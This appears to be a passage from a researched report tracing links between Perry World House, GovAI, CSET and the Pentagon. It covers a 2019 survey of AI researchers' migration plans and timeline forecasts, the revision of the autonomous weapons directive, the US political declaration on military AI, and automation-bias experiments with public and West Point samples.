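The United States' lead was larger than the first column shows, because 209 respondents already lived there. Only 22% of the sample neither lived in the country nor thought they might move there. Among respondents in the United States, 37% did not expect to move to any other country, compared with 23% or fewer elsewhere. About half of those with a Chinese undergraduate degree thought they might move to China, compared with only around 5% of the others.

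When they considered a move, 91% of respondents thought professional opportunities were important, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate and 60% personal relations. Immigration rules mattered to fewer of them, with 47% saying the ease of getting into the destination country was important and 24% saying the same of immigration difficulties where they lived. The 24% is low partly because citizens have no such difficulties. The figure was 40% among people in the United States whose first degree came from another country, which the team used as a rough sign of foreign citizenship.

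Zwetsloot and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle for the United States was its immigration law, while China's was its limited appeal. The claim about China is well supported, but the one about the United States is less secure. The 69% is the share of US residents who thought visas were a serious problem for AI research in the country, not the share of researchers who had left or stayed away because of them. Zwetsloot and colleagues also cite an earlier CSET survey of people with AI doctorates from American universities. Of those who had chosen to leave the country, 33% cited the immigration system as highly relevant, but 58% cited jobs abroad and 57% family and friends. Visas clearly mattered, but this evidence doesn't show that they were the main reason for leaving. The British figure of 44% is also imprecise, since only 54 respondents lived in Britain.

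Respondents answered the survey in 2019, before the pandemic closed borders and before an American executive order in June 2020 suspended H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to where researchers want to live in 2026.

### When machines might match people

The team asked respondents to forecast when "human-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning machines that could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Some respondents gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others gave the number of years after which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and combined the curves by taking the medians of their parameters. This gave a 10% chance by 2034, a 50% chance by 2060 and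 a 90% chance by 2107. The forecast is based on 289 people, because many of the 524 respondents skipped these questions.

The two sets of questions should produce the same dates, but people who started from probabilities gave much earlier ones. The 2016 survey found the same effect. If the wording of a question can move the answer by many years, 2060 is at best a rough summary of opinion.

In 2016 the equivalent date was 2058, nearly the same, but those respondents were forecasting something harder, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Giving nearly the same date for an easier test would mean that researchers had become slightly more cautious. The 49 people who answered in both years and kept the old definition moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

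For narrower tasks, however, respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than those in 2016 on 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 survey required a laboratory to have achieved the result publicly and the 2016 survey required only that it be feasible. The forecast for an AI-written novel reaching the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought that progress in language models might explain this change. But each milestone received only about 37 forecasts on average, and statistical tests of the overall change gave conflicting results.

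Events have overtaken several of these dates:

| Milestone | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2019 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best poker players | mid-2021 | not asked | July 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | late 2033 | early 2024 | March 2020 |
| Find a serious flaw in widely used software | not asked | late 2024 | Done by October 2026 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification | 2031 | 2028 | Done by October 2026 |
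| Prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2056 | 2044 | Largely done by November 2026 |
| Beat the best human players at *Angry Birds* | mid-2020 | late 2022 | Not done by June 2022 |

The first two were already settled when the forecasting paper came out. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 software flaws in October 2026 alone and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That doesn't show when the first such discovery happened, so the forecast of late 2024 may have been quite accurate. The Python milestone now looks modest, because by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of whole commercial games, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

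The mathematical forecast was the least accurate. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). This was 18 years earlier than the 2019 respondents had forecast and 30 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had. The milestone also required AI to do such work routinely and to think of the theorems itself. Humans had posed this one, so a strict judge might still say the last requirement has not been met.

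Researchers overestimated progress in some areas. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by January 2022, but only two were. The 2019 forecasts implied between one and two, and one was reached. Both groups expected the first to be *Angry Birds*, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this milestone had not been reached because no large laboratory had bothered to try.

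It is too early to know whether the 2060 forecast is right. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, answered 2047. These dates are earlier than 2060, but the questions differ. The panel's question compared AI with very good professionals rather than median workers, which should make the date later. It also excluded most physical work and the possibility that the event never happens, which should make the date earlier. The panel was not a sample of conference authors either, so the gap of about ten years doesn't measure how far researchers' opinions have moved since 2019.

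Respondents in 2019 were mostly hopeful about the long-run effects of human-level machines. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that the effects would be extremely good for humanity and a 2% chance that they would be extremely bad (the survey's example was human extinction). The median chance of an extremely bad outcome had been 5% in 2016. But the mean in 2019 was 7%, because a minority thought such an outcome much more likely.

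### Who did what

According to the author note in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe, Zhang, Horowitz and Markus Anderljung of GovAI designed the research. Zhang and Anderljung gathered the data, and Zhang analysed them with Noemi Dreksler, also of GovAI. All five wrote the paper with Lauren Kahn, who was then at Perry World House. GovAI therefore did most of the practical work, while Perry World House contributed to the design and the writing. The University of Pennsylvania's ethics review board granted the study an exemption.

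The survey found that researchers had little trust in the military, which helped to fund the project through the Minerva Research Initiative, the Pentagon's programme for funding social science. The same Minerva grant supported Horowitz's work on the immigration report. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and an Open Philanthropy grant to Oxford also supported the survey.

CSET contributed more than Zwetsloot's work as an author. Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledged its institutional support, and several of its staff, including Helen Toner and Dewey Murdick, commented on the survey and the analysis. Zhang and colleagues also thanked CSET, among other organisations, for research support in 2022. Kahn's role grew as the work went on. She provided research assistance and editorial support for the January 2021 report and co-authored the other three papers. Horowitz and Dafoe used a randomising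 tool to decide the order of their names on the conference paper.

By June 2022, when the forecasting paper appeared, Zhang had a post at Syracuse University as well as at GovAI, Dafoe was at DeepMind and Kahn was at the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz still gave Perry World House as his affiliation, though he had joined the Pentagon in April. The team planned to score the forecasts as AI reached more milestones, and recommended surveying larger samples of researchers over longer periods. But Horowitz's 2024 CV lists no publication with Dafoe outside this survey, which suggests that the partnership between Perry World House and GovAI did not outlast it.

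## From Perry World House to CSET and the Pentagon

Two researchers, Margarita Konaev and Lauren Kahn, worked at both Perry World House and CSET, but neither went directly from one to the other. Kahn also worked in a Pentagon office led by Horowitz, where the group's ideas had their best chance of becoming government policy.

### Two indirect routes to CSET

Konaev studies urban warfare and the Russian military. She held postdoctoral fellowships at Perry World House and at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, then worked in marketing and communications at Gartner, a research and consulting company, before she joined CSET. In April 2021, while still at CSET, she became an adjunct senior fellow in the CNAS programme where Horowitz held the same kind of post, according to CNAS (2021). She has therefore held posts at three of the four institutions, but her job at Gartner makes it unlikely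 that Perry World House was training her for CSET.

Kahn was a research fellow at Perry World House and helped launch its project on emerging technologies and global politics. According to CSET's *Lauren Kahn* profile, she then moved to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where she worked on defence innovation, and later to CSET. In mid-2026 CSET's *Our Team* page listed her as a senior research analyst but no longer listed Konaev. Helen Toner, the former GovAI affiliate, was by then CSET's executive director.

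### Horowitz's office at the Pentagon

From April 2022 to August 2024, Horowitz was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, and directed the new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Colin Kahl, who hired him, told Krueger that the office was supposed to look for technologies the military might need and work out how to use them. Horowitz also dealt with budget and procurement officials. One of his projects was the Replicator Initiative, which aimed to give American forces large numbers of cheap, expendable drones by August 2025.

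Kahn worked there on loan from CSET, under a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities. She helped develop national and international policies on AI and autonomy and turn strategy into budget decisions, according to a later biography on the website LLRX. Neither biography dates the loan. A paper she wrote with Horowitz in June 2023 still listed her affiliation as CFR, so she probably arrived after early 2023, when the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons and the United States announced its declaration on military AI. It is also unclear how long she and Horowitz overlapped.

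### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, and a revised version took effect on 25 January 2023. Kahl's policy office produced the revision and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved it, according to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Kahl credited Horowitz with a "blueprint" for how the military could use autonomous weapons, AI and robotics. He didn't name the document, but he called it an instruction to the whole department, which fits the directive.

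The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review them before development and again before deployment unless specific exemptions apply, according to DoD ManTech. The revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through, and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Experts told the outlet that the changes would help people developing robotic weapons. The revision may therefore have sped up such weapons as much as it restrained them.

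The directive's future is now uncertain. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the update sped up deployment, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. A House committee's draft defence bill also called for an update, while a Senate panel approved more detailed rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

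Much of the argument is again about definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter wording. The CSIS paper went further and proposed treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would complicate the test that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2015, which depends on whether a person chose the target. If software finds and ranks the targets and an officer approves the first on the list within seconds, it is debatable whether the officer or the software chose the target.

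The 90 days ran out in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners want it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Sasha Baker, Horowitz's direct superior, had told Krueger that she expected the Trump administration to keep much of what Horowitz's team put in place. So far she seems right about the interest in cheap drones, but the safeguards are less certain to survive.

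### The political declaration

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at The Hague in February 2023. It endorsed the rules for its own forces and invited other countries to do the same. Krueger reports that Horowitz wrote the declaration. By 27 November 2024, 58 countries had signed on, including Britain, Germany, Israel and Ukraine, but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

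The declaration puts into practice the first of the thirteen CBMs that Horowitz and Scharre described in 2021, the promotion of norms through published principles. Under Provision G, as quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), states should also train the people who use or approve military AI, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". None of the thirteen CBMs covered this. The 2021 report described automation bias mainly as a danger in nuclear early warning, while Provision G applies to military AI in general.

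A state can train its own officers without anyone else's consent, whereas an autonomous incidents agreement is useless unless rivals join. Not needing rivals to join probably made the declaration easier to endorse, but it also limits what the declaration can do about accidental war, because the countries most likely to enter one with the United States have not endorsed it.

Horowitz told Krueger that one source of the declaration was an article he had co-written at Perry World House with a former Penn undergraduate. He named neither the article nor its co-author, but Kahn fits the description, and Horowitz's CV lists two 2021 articles by the pair on CBMs, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and *The Washington Quarterly*. Horowitz didn't mention the CNAS report. His account is good evidence that he took ideas from Perry World House into government, since he was there. But he wrote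 both texts and was speaking to his own university's alumni magazine.

In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still described the declaration as one of the leading international efforts to set norms for military AI, but their figure of nearly 60 endorsements was from October 2024. It is unclear whether the Trump administration is still asking other countries to join.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

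Provision G assumes that people who understand AI better will rely on it more sensibly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested a similar assumption in a 2022 survey experiment. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would come closest to trusting it the right amount. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

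The sample was about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. It was representative of all adults in Australia, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, but only of urban adults in China and Russia. Participants had to use an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. They then did ten real rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

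After each answer, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. The experiment randomly varied three things about the advice:

- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether it was correct.

This gives eight combinations. In a ninth condition, the control, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

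Participants switched 23% of the time after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn then estimated how the chance of switching after advice from an AI varied with a person's background in AI, holding other characteristics constant:

| Background in AI | Chance of switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
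| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape. People also switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested, but by less than two percentage points. This description mattered less to people who distrusted AI in general. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of those with a perfect score.

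Horowitz and Kahn acknowledged that they had studied only one military task, with no civilian comparison, and had surveyed the public rather than people who do such work. The study also measured switching, which is not the same as automation bias, because somebody who changes a wrong answer on good advice is using the system properly. The main curve therefore shows how much people relied on AI, not how often they relied on it wrongly. The experiment randomised the advice but not people's knowledge, so something else about the experts may explain why they switched less. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the estimate for experts, at the right-hand end of the curve, is the least certain.

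### The same test at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn had justified surveying the public partly by saying they had no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Their 2026 paper with Laura Resnick Samotin, of the United States Military Academy at West Point, casts doubt on that. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets there and compared the results with those of 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

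This time Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias directly. They looked at the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, and counted how often people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Cadets did so in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9%. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

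The more common mistake was to ignore good advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the rounds and the public in 45.1%. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer rather than suspicious of the AI. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a single course of training will fix both errors.

The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample did and were more likely to say they worried about its dangers. They also paid attention to whether the adviser had been well tested, while the young people in the public sample hardly did. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be the reason, but they say they can't prove it. Cadets are a selected group, and the public had answered three years earlier, mostly before people had used chatbots. We also can't learn much about experienced officers in a war from students looking at pictures of aeroplanes.

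### From individual users to whole organisations

Both experiments tested individuals, but a soldier's trust in a machine also depends on the machine's design and the army's training. The CSET report *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines individual users, design and training.

In its discussion of users, the paper used Tesla's driver-assistance software as its example. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent out software with more warnings, but did not require training. The paper also repeated the idea behind the experiment, that a little familiarity with a technology can make people overconfident.

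For design, they compared Airbus and Boeing aircraft. Airbus sets hard limits that stop pilots from taking the plane outside its safe range, while Boeing lets pilots override warnings. Both approaches have worked well, but two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after Boeing added software it had not properly explained to pilots.

The military comparison is the most useful because the equipment is similar. The army's Patriot and the navy's AEGIS can both track and shoot down incoming threats without human input. The army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode and trained its crews with rote drills. In 2003 Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, which killed three people in total. In some of them, a person had confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. The navy taught AEGIS crews to rely more on their own judgement. But in 1988 the crew of the USS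 *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although AEGIS had correctly identified it as civilian.

Kahn and colleagues concluded that keeping a human "in the loop" can't prevent every accident. They recommended standards for what users must understand, consistent design, and regular reviews of an organisation's rules. A few famous disasters show why requiring a person to approve each attack is not enough, though they can't show whether the army's approach or the navy's is safer overall. This supports the condition about testing and training in Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 account of meaningful human control.

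### The ties in 2025 and 2026

Horowitz and Kahn have kept writing together since Horowitz returned to Penn. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (June 2025), they argued against regulating AI on the model of nuclear weapons. CSET's notice of the piece gave Horowitz's affiliation as CFR, not Penn. Their argument fits the view in the 2018 CNAS report that AI is more like electricity than a bomb. The two have also written about one-way attack drones, which let armed groups as well as states strike accurately at low cost, according to LLRX.

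Perry World House's main recent project on advanced AI was with the research organisation RAND. In September 2025 they published five papers on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match or beat humans across a wide range of tasks. Horowitz was one of five editors of the collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). CNAS, CSET and GovAI did not commission the papers, but there is a funder in common. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Longview supported the RAND initiative behind the project, and Longview later helped to pay for Perry World House's work on nuclear competition.

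Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes mainly from a long period in which countries can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem because competitors cut corners on safety, much as Scharre and Horowitz feared in 2021. Both positions depend on whether countries in a close race would be open with each other, and Brundage's account of competitive pressure gives reason to doubt that they would.

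James Fearon argues that AGI won't make it safe to attack a nuclear power, since nobody could test a disarming first strike and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. He worries more about small groups gaining access to weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that a false belief can be dangerous too, because a government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack first.

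Arms control for AI is difficult because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's secrets to tell them apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. The idea resembles the markings for autonomous systems in the 2021 CNAS report and has the same weakness, since a state that gains from concealment has little reason to mark its systems honestly. To address this, they would give companies a commercial reason to comply, such as access to government contracts and lucrative markets.
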